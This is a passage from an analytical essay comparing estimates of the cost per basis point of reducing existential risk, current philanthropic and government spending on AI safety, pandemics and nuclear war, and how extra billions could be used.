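SoGive later compiled the answers in *Thresholds 1: what does good look like for longtermism* (longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most). The median low, middle and high figures were $100 million, $1 billion and $5.17 billion. SoGive derived a tentative threshold of £750 million per basis point from the $1 billion median. The list is a poor basis for a threshold because it mixes Sempere's values of $99 billion and upwards with other people's prices, and because SoGive was unsure whether everyone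 meant a reduction over the same period.

In September 2022 Zhang added a warning to his post that his figures were off-the-cuff and "very not robust". He now saw more reasons to think they were too low than too high. He also worried that later work and large decisions would rely on them, producing an information cascade in which people copy one another's numbers and take the agreement for evidence. The worry was reasonable, given that Sempere mentions an unpublished list of prices for the movement's activities whose author worked backwards from Zhang's estimate.

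### Cotra's last dollar

Zhang's thread also discussed a much higher figure from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a January 2021 podcast by Wiblin and Harris, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the foundation, described how it thought about its "last dollar". If a foundation with a fixed sum to give away ranks its options from best to worst, its last dollar goes to the worst project it would still fund. It should turn down any grant that would achieve less per dollar than that project.

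To estimate the cost-effectiveness of the last dollar spent on existential risk, Open Philanthropy looked for a fallback option that could absorb a great deal of money. It studied research to speed up the response to new pathogens and estimated a cost of about $200 trillion per world saved. Zhang divided this by 10,000 to get $20 billion per basis point. The result puzzled him because it was 20 to 200 times his own range and seemed inconsistent with what the foundation funded.

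Open Philanthropy made the estimate to find out whether its existential risk work could use all of the foundation's money without resorting to far-fetched projects. Cotra described the result as conservative, a lower bound on what marginal money could achieve, and she thought that work on AI was more cost-effective. A lower bound on the benefit of a dollar is an upper bound on the cost of a basis point, so a basis point should cost at most $20 billion if the pathogen estimate is right.

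Such a floor helps a foundation decide whether to fund existential risk reduction at all. As Sempere points out, it is much less help in choosing between projects within the field. A project at $2 billion per basis point would be ten times as cost-effective as the fallback, but it would still be a bad use of a limited budget if there were enough projects at $200 million per basis point to use up the money.

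### Sempere's upper and lower thresholds

Sempere sets a demanding threshold for the cost per basis point. He supposes that funders concerned with existential risk hold $3 billion to $15 billion, and that the risk over roughly the next century is 7% to 30%. If they could spend all of the money to remove all of the risk, they should be happy to do so. Dividing the money by the risk gives an average of about $5.4 million per basis point, with a range of $1.5 million to $13 million. He would enthusiastically fund any project at that price. The calculation doesn't imply that such projects exist, and the figure would double if the funders' wealth doubled, even if the projects stayed the same.

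Sempere bases his other threshold on the largest effort humanity could plausibly organise against a threat such as AI or a pandemic. He imagines 10 million to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years, each paid $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and lowering the risk from 100% to zero. This would cost roughly $3 billion per basis point, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion. He would reject any project that costs more per basis point, though he grants that a limit for humanity as a whole does not strictly apply to a small donor.

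This limit is too strict because it assumes a starting risk of 100%, which spreads the cost over 10,000 basis points. If the total risk is 1 in 6, as Ord estimates, the same effort removes only 1,667 basis points and costs about $18 billion per basis point, which happens to be close to Cotra's floor. A donor who applied the $3 billion limit might reject projects that are more cost-effective than the imagined all-out effort.

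### Estimates for AI safety

Sempere bases his estimate for AI safety research on the field's total cost and effect so far. He assumes that the field has lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, that it employs 300 to 10,000 people at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, and that they have worked in it for three to seven years on average. These assumptions give a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. SoGive's editors suspected that the risk reduction could be larger and the field smaller than he assumed, which would lower the cost per basis point, but also that each person could cost more.

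Sempere's simulations give summary costs that differ by a factor of more than 10,000, depending on how the results are averaged. The median cost is $27 million per basis point, but the mean is about $94 billion, because in a few simulations the field achieved almost nothing and the cost per basis point was enormous. A funder who wants the largest expected reduction should instead average the basis points per dollar, which corresponds to $7.4 million per basis point.

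*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates how much existential risk one career averts. It measures this in microdooms, which are one-in-a-million chances of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make a basis point. The simplest version assumes that growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people would reduce the risk linearly by ten percentage points. Each new person would then avert about 10 microdooms, and ten careers would avert a basis point. At $2 million per career, a basis point would cost about $20 million. But Ord puts the total existential risk from AI at ten percent, so on his estimate this version assumes that 10,000 people would eliminate the risk entirely.

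Another version assumes that 10% of the people have 90% of the impact. A typical person then averts between 10 and 270 microdooms, while the mean is 286, which is above the 90th percentile. If impact is distributed this way, a funder who pays for many researchers but misses the few exceptional ones will get far less impact per researcher than the mean.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a more recent attempt by a first-year university student, assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort lowers the risk by 5% in relative terms. This figure is based on a forum comment suggesting 5–10%, and the student acknowledges that nobody has measured it. The piece used a default risk of 0.75% and attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a reader found that the group had published 25%. The student now endorses the piece only as an illustration of what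 sceptical assumptions imply.

The doubling rule is still useful because it can be combined with other people's estimates of the risk. The student estimates the field's total effort at roughly 15,000 researcher-years, so doubling it at $150,000 per researcher-year would cost $2.25 billion. The resulting 5% relative cut in risk would be 50 basis points on Ord's 10% estimate for AI, but only 1.9 basis points on the superforecasters' 0.38%. The cost per basis point is therefore $45 million using Ord's estimate, or about $1.2 billion using the superforecasters'.

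Sempere also quotes an illustration from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6%. He converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. That looks like a mistake, because 0.6% is 60 basis points, which makes the cost $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives the main estimates as a cost per basis point of existential risk reduction. The last column divides $3 billion by that cost, assuming it stays constant as spending increases.

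| Source and method | Event and period | Cost per basis point | What $3 billion buys, in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere, funds divided by risk | Existential catastrophe, about a century | $5.4 million | 560 |
| Stein-Perlman, judgement | Existential catastrophe, period unclear | $25–50 million | 60–120 |
| Sempere, AI safety field so far | Existential catastrophe, period not stated | $27 million (range $1.8 million to $1.25 billion) | 110 (range 2.4 to 1,670) |
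| Kiely, backwards from global health | Extinction, 100 years | $34–340 million | 9–88 |
| Doubling AI safety research, Ord's odds | Existential catastrophe from AI, 100 years | $45 million | 67 |
| Zhang, judgement | Existential catastrophe, period unclear | $100 million to $1 billion | 3–30 |
| Rethink Priorities, illustration | Existential catastrophe, period not stated | $133–333 million | 9–23 |
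| Skade, loss of funds | Existential catastrophe, 100 years | $154 million | 19 |
| Habryka, judgement | Existential catastrophe, period unclear | $1 billion | 3 |
| Doubling AI safety research, superforecasters' odds | Extinction from AI, by 2100 | $1.2 billion | 2.5 |
| Sempere, largest possible effort | One existential threat, period not stated | $3 billion (range $400 million to $23 billion) | 1 (range 0.13 to 7.5) |
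| Shulman and Thornley, preferred assumption | At least 5 billion deaths, a decade | $8 billion | 0.4 |
| Cotra, last-dollar floor | Loss of the world, period not stated | At most $20 billion | At least 0.15 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious assumption | At least 5 billion deaths, a decade | $40 billion | 0.075 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, survey, engineered pandemic | Extinction, by 2100 | $125 billion | 0.024 |
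| Matheny, asteroid defence | Extinction, a century | $4 trillion | 0.00075 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, survey, natural pandemic | Extinction, by 2100 | $5 trillion | 0.0006 |

The lowest estimates can't apply to a budget of this size. At $5.4 million per basis point, $3 billion would remove a third of all the existential risk in Ord's table, and at $1.8 million it would remove all of it. One reader of SoGive's post thought that work to slow down AI could easily cost as little as $1 million per basis point. That could be true of a few small grants, but at that rate $3 billion would remove 3,000 basis points, nearly twice Ord's total.

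### Why the figures differ so much

The costs per basis point in the table range from $5.4 million to $5 trillion, a factor of nearly a million. Much of this range comes from comparing different kinds of spending. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count the full cost of a general $250 billion health programme as spending on extinction risk, while the AI figures are for research with one purpose. If a targeted biosecurity project achieved the same 1% relative reduction in risk for $2.5 billion, it would cost $1.25 billion per basis point using the survey's estimate for engineered pandemics. That is about the same as the cost for AI safety using the superforecasters' odds.

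Shulman and Thornley's figures for a $400 billion package of government measures cover catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. The package's cost per basis point would be higher than the table shows if it counted only extinction risk.

Some of the figures are averages and some are marginal. Sempere's figure for AI safety covers everything the field has done so far, including the early work that may have mattered most, while Zhang and Habryka were thinking about the next grant. In Skade's answers, the average and marginal figures differ by a factor of only about two, so this distinction explains little of the spread unless returns fall much faster than he supposed.

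Optimism probably explains more, because the lowest judgements come from people who believe in the work, some of whom are paid to fund it. They may know things that outsiders don't, but they also chose the field because they expected it to do good. SoGive thought that charities' estimates of their own cost-effectiveness were likely to be biased. Sempere's figure for AI safety also leaves out any harm done by the field. He notes that members of the rationalist community, which overlaps with AI safety, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that concern about powerful AI may have drawn less scrupulous companies into building it.

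A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* quotes default settings from Rethink Priorities in which 30% of the AI projects that have any effect make things worse. If the bad effects are as large as the good ones, the net risk reduction is 40% of what it would be if every effect were good, so each basis point costs 2.5 times as much. If the bad effects are more than about 2.3 times as large as the good ones, the work raises risk on balance, so there is no cost per basis point to estimate.

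Selection makes the best-looking projects look better than they are. Suppose a funder compares 100 projects that would each really cost $1 billion per basis point, and its estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The most attractive project will then appear to cost around $3 million per basis point. Even an honest funder can be wrong by a factor of 300, because it has picked the project whose cost it underestimated most. This is why Zhang insisted on resilient estimates, and it is a good reason to be suspicious of any single project advertised at a few million dollars per basis point.

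### What would narrow the range

Randomised trials can't measure whether a project prevents an existential catastrophe. Sempere thinks funders could learn more from intermediate results, such as laws passed or useful research produced, and from natural experiments. For example, a fellowship programme could compare applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected, pooling several years of applicants to get a large enough sample. SoGive suggests estimating the average for a category of projects, because estimates for individual projects would be falsely precise. It also suggests surveying funders, charities and experts. A survey would be more informative if people wrote down their figures before seeing anyone else's, which people who answered in 2021 were not required to do.

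Better data on costs would only partly narrow the range of estimates. The student's calculation uses a September 2025 count of about 1,100 people working on AI safety, a much firmer number than Sempere's 300 to 10,000. If each has cost $110,000 a year for five years, the field has cost about $600 million. Dividing that by Sempere's range for the risk reduction, 1 to 200 basis points, gives $3 million to $600 million per basis point. The range shrinks from a factor of 700 to a factor of 200, and all of the remaining spread comes from the judgement about how much risk the field has removed.

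Evidence on that judgement is harder to get, but researchers can collect some. The cost depends a good deal on whether safety methods developed on today's AI systems still work on later, more capable ones. If they mostly fail, the research has produced little except experience, and the true cost is near the top of the range or above it. Researchers can check this with each new generation of models. A funder could also require grantees to predict the result, and give less weight to the estimates of those who predict badly.

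## Current spending, and whether a few billion dollars more could be used well

Most of the cost estimates for AI safety date from years when the field spent between $100 million and $200 million a year. It now spends several times as much. An extra $3 billion spread over five years, or $600 million a year, would have multiplied the field's budget then. Today it would add about half, and it could add only a few percent if the new fortunes from AI companies reach charities. For engineered pandemics and nuclear war, how much the money would add depends on whether one compares it with private giving or with government budgets.

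### Spending on AI risk

The largest charitable funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (mostly recruiting and training people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. These totals seem to exclude its grants for AI policy.

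A commitment is not a year's spending. The 2026 figure includes more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, over two years, and probably $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, over three. If two or three years is typical, $1 billion of commitments pays for about $330 million to $500 million of work a year. Differences of this kind may explain why Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, put the whole world's AI safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, less than Coefficient Giving alone committed that year. (The title refers to orders of magnitude, and to an economist's estimate of the ideal budget. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also judge current efforts far too small.)

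The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, is much richer but has given far less to this work. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with a stake worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, mostly to community organisations. In 2024 it gave $7.6 million, and Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that about $2 million of that went to AI safety.

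The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience". It gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It promised at least $1 billion for the year from March 2026, divided among life sciences, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). By December it had approved $1 billion and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026).

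Only part of this money concerns catastrophes. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba reported that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants for its resilience programme, which covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The full $25 billion also includes Alzheimer's research, so counting all of it as spending on existential risk would overstate the budget.

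The pledges from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, are larger still and even less certain. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each was worth $3.7 billion, which put the pledge at about $21 billion. After the company went public later that year at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued the pledge at $112 billion. The increase came from the company's higher valuation and could disappear if the share price falls. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a charitable fund, and staff have pledged shares of their own. The donors have not said how much of this will go to existential risk, and global health and animal welfare charities are also hoping for some of it.

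Governments spend much less on AI risk than these donors could. Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the best funded of the government institutes, has had more than £60 million a year, and its American counterpart started with around $10 million. The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million, some of it private, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. All the institutes together probably spend between $100 million and $200 million a year, and some of that goes to ordinary product testing and standards.

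AI companies may well spend more on their own safety work than everything above, but they do not publish comparable figures. Their promises are poor evidence of what they spend. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new safety team, but disbanded the team within a year.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results. AI data centres account for much of it. At that rate, the four companies spend as much as Coefficient Giving's $1 billion in about 12 hours, and $3 billion in a day and a half. Safety is probably neglected, as people who cite such ratios often argue, but a donor can't infer from them what another dollar for research would achieve, because a data centre costs much more than a research group.

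### Spending on pandemics and nuclear war

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Governments spend far more on biological threats in general. In recent years the United States has spent close to $3 billion a year developing and stockpiling vaccines, drugs and equipment for pandemics and for biological and other attacks. Most of this protects against known dangers such as anthrax, smallpox and influenza. Very little of it would help against a pathogen designed to evade existing drugs.

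Private donors give perhaps $30 million to $50 million a year to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and the field lost its largest foundation when the MacArthur Foundation withdrew in the early 2020s. Governments spend roughly $3 billion a year on securing nuclear material, stopping its spread and inspecting reactors, and the United States provides most of this. They also spend about $100 billion a year on nuclear weapons, which defence ministries would count as prevention because they believe the weapons deter war, though disarmament campaigners see the weapons as the source of the danger. Neither government figure is much help in estimating what diplomats and researchers could do with more money.

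The table shows the effect of adding $600 million a year for five years. The figures are round, and the government totals include a lot of spending on less severe risks.

| Threat | Private giving per year | Government spending per year | Effect of another $600 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Over $1 billion (2026 commitments) | $100–200 million | Adds about half to the total |
| Engineered pandemics | $150–200 million | Close to $3 billion (United States, all biological threats) | Multiplies private giving by four or five, adds a fifth to the American budget |
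| Nuclear war | $30–50 million | About $3 billion, excluding weapons | Multiplies private giving by 13 to 21, adds a fifth to government spending |

The AI row may soon be out of date. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated, in what KSL calls "napkin math", that American AI fortunes could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If a tenth of that went to AI risk, $600 million a year would add about 16% to that tenth. If all of it did, which is unlikely, $600 million would add under 2%.

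### Diminishing returns

Good projects run out, so the hundredth grant in a field usually achieves less than the first. A simple way to model this is to assume that each doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk. If a doubling removes k basis points, then adding A dollars to a field that already spends S dollars removes:

k × log₂((S + A) / S) basis points

Suppose k is 10 and somebody adds $3 billion in one year. In a field that spends $200 million, the total rises 16-fold to $3.2 billion, which is four doublings, so the money removes 40 basis points at an average of $75 million each. In a field that spends $20 billion, the total rises to $23 billion, which is a fifth of a doubling, so the money removes 2 basis points at about $1.5 billion each.

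The average cost doesn't show how fast returns fall in the small field. The marginal cost of a basis point is 0.69 × S / k, so it rises in proportion to spending. In the small field, the first basis point costs about $14 million and the last about $220 million. In the large field, the cost rises only from $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion. A donor with $3 million would therefore get 100 times as much risk reduction from the small field as from the large one, but a donor with $3 billion would get only 20 times as much.

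In the small field, the same donor would do better by spreading the money out. An extra $600 million a year for five years would raise annual spending from $200 million to $800 million, or two doublings each year. If each year's work matters equally, that adds up to ten doublings, compared with four if the whole sum is spent at once. In the large field, the timing makes almost no difference.

The model is a simplification that fails at very low and very high spending. It implies infinite returns for a field that spends nothing, and it implies that enough money could remove more risk than exists. It also assumes that each doubling of spending has the same value within a field and across fields. Ten basis points per doubling is plausible for AI given Ord's estimate of the risk, but it would be absurd for asteroids, where the total risk is a hundredth of a basis point.

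Small fields can also have rising returns at first. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held back early work on AI safety. It adds that in early 2025 better AI systems made safety experiments more practical, so the main shortages became funding and talent. Each doubling of spending may therefore achieve more today than it did in 2015. If so, the price per basis point of risk reduction has risen less than the sixfold growth in Coefficient Giving's AI budget since 2024 would suggest.

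In the model, the effect of extra money depends heavily on how much other donors spend. The next table applies the student's rule of a 5% relative cut in AI risk per doubling of cumulative effort, starting from $2.25 billion. It adds $3 billion to various amounts that others might spend over the next five years, and treats the published odds as the risk that remains after their spending. The trend down the columns matters more than any single entry.

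| What others spend over five years | Doublings that $3 billion adds | Cost per basis point, Ord's odds | Cost per basis point, superforecasters' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.22 | $49 million | $1.3 billion |
| $5 billion | 0.50 | $120 million | $3.1 billion |
| $18.5 billion | 0.19 | $300 million | $7.9 billion |

The middle row assumes that giving continues at about $1 billion a year, and the last row assumes that a tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion arrives each year. A donor who ignores other donors' giving would overstate the value of the money by a factor of two to six, which is still a smaller error than choosing the wrong odds.

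### People, grantmakers and projects

A field can only use money as fast as it can find people to do the work. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year with overheads, $600 million pays for 3,000 researchers for a year. The September 2025 count found about 1,100 people working on AI safety. The field could not hire 3,000 more in a year without lowering its standards, and the best candidates have other offers. Coefficient Giving reports that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies.

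More people want to enter the field than training programmes can take. MATS, which places newcomers with experienced researchers, runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits 4–7% of applicants. Some of those it rejects would surely do useful work, but they would need supervision from senior researchers, who are already in demand elsewhere and take years to train.

Funders can partly get around this by paying for things other than people. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging grantees to ask for more computing power, which can absorb very large sums. It also encourages higher salaries, but their benefit is harder to judge. Doubling the pay of 1,100 people from $150,000 to $300,000 would cost another $165 million a year, and the only extra work would come from people who would otherwise have left or never joined.

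Biosecurity has room for more spending because it can use equipment, which doesn't require experienced supervisors. Coefficient Giving's plan against engineered pandemics has four parts: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that resist airborne infection, detection systems that work on unknown pathogens, and rapid development of drugs and vaccines. If a respirator cost $30, $1 billion would buy 33 million of them, and the main constraint would be factory capacity. A shortage of experienced people would probably limit nuclear policy less than AI, at least for the first tens of millions of dollars, because the nuclear field has lost funding and has experienced people who could return. Beyond that, the harder problem is that governments have to agree to whatever the experts propose.

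Grantmakers' time is the next limit. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, worth $157 million in total, or less than $800,000 each on average. A funder would need nearly 4,000 grants of that size to spend $3 billion. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution, and 19 grants of that size would use up the $3 billion. But someone has to find 19 groups that deserve that much, and often has to help create them. Coefficient Giving says that starting a new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar at first, but adds more capacity later.

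In March 2026 the foundation's chief executive warned that this work might keep its AI giving from rising dramatically that year. Within months, the foundation was on course to nearly triple that giving. The field could therefore take more money than its main funder had expected. This is evidence against the claim that the field has no room for more funding, but it doesn't show that the money is achieving as much as before.

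The foundation sped up partly by examining each grant less. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from the first conversation. This may be sensible when staff time is short, but quick decisions raise the risk of choosing projects because someone overestimated them. The earlier example of 100 equally good projects shows how large that error can be. Coefficient Giving still names staff time as the main obstacle to doing more. A new donor with $3 billion but no experienced grantmakers would be competing to hire them, and they are scarcer than money.

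### Spending now or later

The case for spending soon on AI starts from the possibility that more money is coming. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the reasoning of Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens. He argued in December 2025 that if a group of charities will receive a great deal of money next year, a dollar is worth more to them now.

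Suppose yearly spending on AI risk goes from $1 billion to $4 billion over three years. Under the doubling model, a dollar at the end of that time buys a quarter as much risk reduction as a dollar today. Invested at 7% a year, today's dollar would have grown to $1.23, so a donor who waited would lose roughly 70% of the effect. Waiting is better only if the donor's investments grow faster than spending in the field, or if the donor learns enough in the meantime to choose much better projects.

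Organisations also need time to hire and plan, and later grants cannot make up for lost time. Coefficient Giving cites this as a reason to expand before the new donors arrive, and argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years. It also thinks that AI able to transform the economy may be only a few years away. If so, a grant that takes three years to produce results may produce them too late.

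Programs that start with small grants can also grow. Coefficient Giving first gave MATS $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS says that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time on AI safety and security. This is an impressive return, but Coefficient Giving chose the example because it succeeded. An estimate of the return on early grants should also include the 2019 grants that failed.

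The best reason to wait is that knowledge improves. In 2015, money for AI safety had to fund theories about systems nobody had built, whereas researchers can now experiment on real ones. Waiting another three years may bring a similar improvement, particularly if AI systems can do much of the research by then. It also gives a donor time to hire grantmakers and see what other donors do. They may give very little. The pledges are not legally binding, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. David Callahan of *Inside Philanthropy* also told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly at first. A donor who spends everything now, assuming others will follow, could leave new organisations without funding in 2029.

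Charities that had counted on the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lost promised grants when the exchange collapsed in 2022, and some had to return money. Kaufman thinks this danger is smaller with donations from Anthropic's staff, because they earned their shares legitimately and nobody would have grounds to take the donations back.

Waiting does less harm when a threat changes slowly. If a risk is spread evenly over a century, a three-year delay gives up about 3% of the benefit, while investment at 7% adds 23% to the budget. This comparison omits the returns on early work, such as trained people, and so would justify waiting forever. Nuclear risk varies over time, so a donor might want to keep some money for when a treaty suddenly becomes possible. For AI, the balance favours spending soon, but over several years, because there are not yet enough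 people to use $3 billion well in one year.

### Money that replaces other money

A grant achieves less than it seems to if someone else would have funded the same work. Suppose a new donor gives $10 million to a laboratory that Coefficient Giving was about to fund. The laboratory does the same work it would have done anyway, and Coefficient Giving keeps its $10 million. In effect, the new donor has paid for whatever Coefficient Giving does next with that money. Little is lost if it funds another safety project that is nearly as good, but if the money leaves the field, the grant has done nothing to reduce existential risk.

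Evidence on how often this happens comes mostly from ordinary charities. The economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 of them and found in 2011 that each dollar of government grants displaced about 75 cents of private donations. This happened because the charities put less effort into fundraising after receiving grants, not because donors lost interest. At that rate, $3 billion would add only $750 million to its recipients' budgets, and each basis point would cost four times as much, unless the displaced donations went to something equally useful.

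Funding for existential risk probably differs, because a few large donors make most of the decisions and talk to each other. Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep turning down good proposals, so if another donor paid for something it had planned to fund, it could fund one of those instead. In 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed for donors other than its main backer, to over $200 million across all its causes, while its main backer also gave more. This is weak evidence that big funders attract other donors rather than drive them away, because the AI boom could have caused both increases.

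The companies are a more worrying case because they need some safety research to sell their products. Customers don't want a system that ignores instructions or deletes their files. If a charity pays for that research, it may just save the companies money. This risk is lower for work that a company has little commercial reason to do, such as an outside check on its claims.

Grants draw people as well as money away from other work. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. The $160 million may let him do much more than he could there, but the gain is only the difference between what he accomplishes at Resolution and what he would have accomplished at the institute, and somebody also has to replace him.

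### Projects that raise the risk

The clearest worry about AI safety funding is that it speeds up AI. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published what they saw as safety research, a method for training a system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. It later became a standard way of making chatbots helpful enough to sell, and the success of ChatGPT set off a race among companies. Somebody would probably have developed the method anyway, so its net effect may have been to start the race a year or two earlier and make models follow instructions better. People who know the history well still disagree about whether the benefit outweighed the harm.

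In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, mainly for a say in how the organisation approached safety. The grant was small compared with the billions that Microsoft invested later, so it is unlikely to have changed the pace of AI development much, but it may have lent OpenAI credibility among people who cared about the risks. No cost-effectiveness estimate made at the time could have reliably shown whether the grant would do more good than harm, let alone by how much.

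Donations can also weaken the groups that are supposed to check AI companies. Many of the new donors own shares in Anthropic, and Transformer raises the concern that they will favour organisations whose work makes the company look responsible over those that want to halt AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and several other safety organisations have no published policy on gifts from AI company staff. Outsiders would have reason to doubt an evaluator that depends on shareholders, even if the money changed none of its findings. Independent money is therefore worth more to such groups, and a $3 billion fund with no stake in AI could supply it.

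In biosecurity, the danger is that research meant to protect people can produce information that others could use to cause harm. In 2018 Canadian researchers who wanted a safer smallpox vaccine published how they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail, for around $100,000. Critics objected that the same steps would help someone make smallpox. In 2021 the American aid agency USAID started a $125 million programme to find unknown animal viruses before they could infect people. Biosecurity experts warned that a public list of the most dangerous ones would help terrorists, and the agency shut the programme in 2023.

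There is no good count of how often such projects do harm. Rethink Priorities' default figure of 30% for AI projects is an assumption, and most harms of this kind would be hard to trace to a grant even after a disaster. A prominent possible example is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory sent them, though a later scientific panel found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, the only deadly attack in the count that Millett and Snyder-Beattie report came from a programme meant to defend against such attacks. The United States responded to the letters by expanding biodefence research, which gave many more people access to dangerous pathogens.

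A single case can't establish a rate, but it suggests which projects to prefer. Research on how to make pathogens more dangerous, even for defensive reasons, trains people and produces knowledge that an attacker could use. The protective equipment and indoor air cleaning that Zaremba lists among the OpenAI Foundation's priorities would help an attacker very little.

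## The government test: cost-benefit analysis for people alive today

American regulators have weighed the costs and benefits of safety rules for more than 40 years. Their method can also put a value on a lower risk of catastrophe. It counts only what people alive today would pay to make themselves safer, so it requires no view about future generations. On the most cautious values that Shulman and Thornley use, the US government should be willing to spend $3 billion if doing so lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by about 0.0005 percentage points over a decade.

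### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million.

Economists get such numbers either by asking people or by studying what they do. American agencies rely mainly on wages. If a job pays $1,420 more than a similar one but has a yearly risk of death that is 1 in 10,000 higher, the workers who take it are accepting $1,420 for the extra risk. Spending on bicycle helmets, smoke alarms and airbags gives similar evidence. European agencies tend to use surveys.

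The $14.2 million figure comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year for changes in prices and real incomes. It was $9.1 million in 2012. American health and environmental agencies used about $12 million for 2021, close to the transport figure for that year. Ord puts the British government's value at only about £2 million.

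Robinson's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* gives an example of how agencies use the number. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected a recent limit on fine particles in the air to cost about $590 million in 2032, prevent at least 2,000 deaths that year, and produce more than $22 billion in benefits. Each American's risk of dying that year would fall by only about 1 in 170,000, but the agency still counted every death it expected to prevent at full value.

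In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency argued that its figures conveyed more certainty than the evidence supported. Robinson objects that leaving out an uncertain benefit encourages people to treat it as zero. There are decades of data on air pollution but nothing comparable on preventing global catastrophes, so an agency that applied the EPA's new standard consistently would not put a dollar value on preventing them.

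The legal requirement to compare costs and benefits applies to regulations, but Congress can spend $3 billion on research without passing that test. Shulman and Thornley are therefore asking governments to extend a familiar method to an area where they have rarely used it.

### Posner's precedent

Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, had already applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), which covered asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. In a talk that Reason reported, he put the cost of a bioterrorist plague that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. By Posner's figures, the research was worth the money if it lowered the yearly risk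 by 1 in 500,000.

For human extinction, Posner used a far lower value of $50,000 per life. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) explains that Posner expected the amount people would pay to avoid a risk to shrink faster than the risk itself, so they might demand almost no compensation for accepting a tiny risk. Posner multiplied $50,000 by 6 billion people and doubled the result to account for future generations, which put the loss from extinction at $600 trillion.

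He applied this to an American particle accelerator, assuming a 1 in 10 million chance each year that it would destroy the Earth. Over ten years, the expected loss came to about $500 million after discounting. That turned a net gain of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million.

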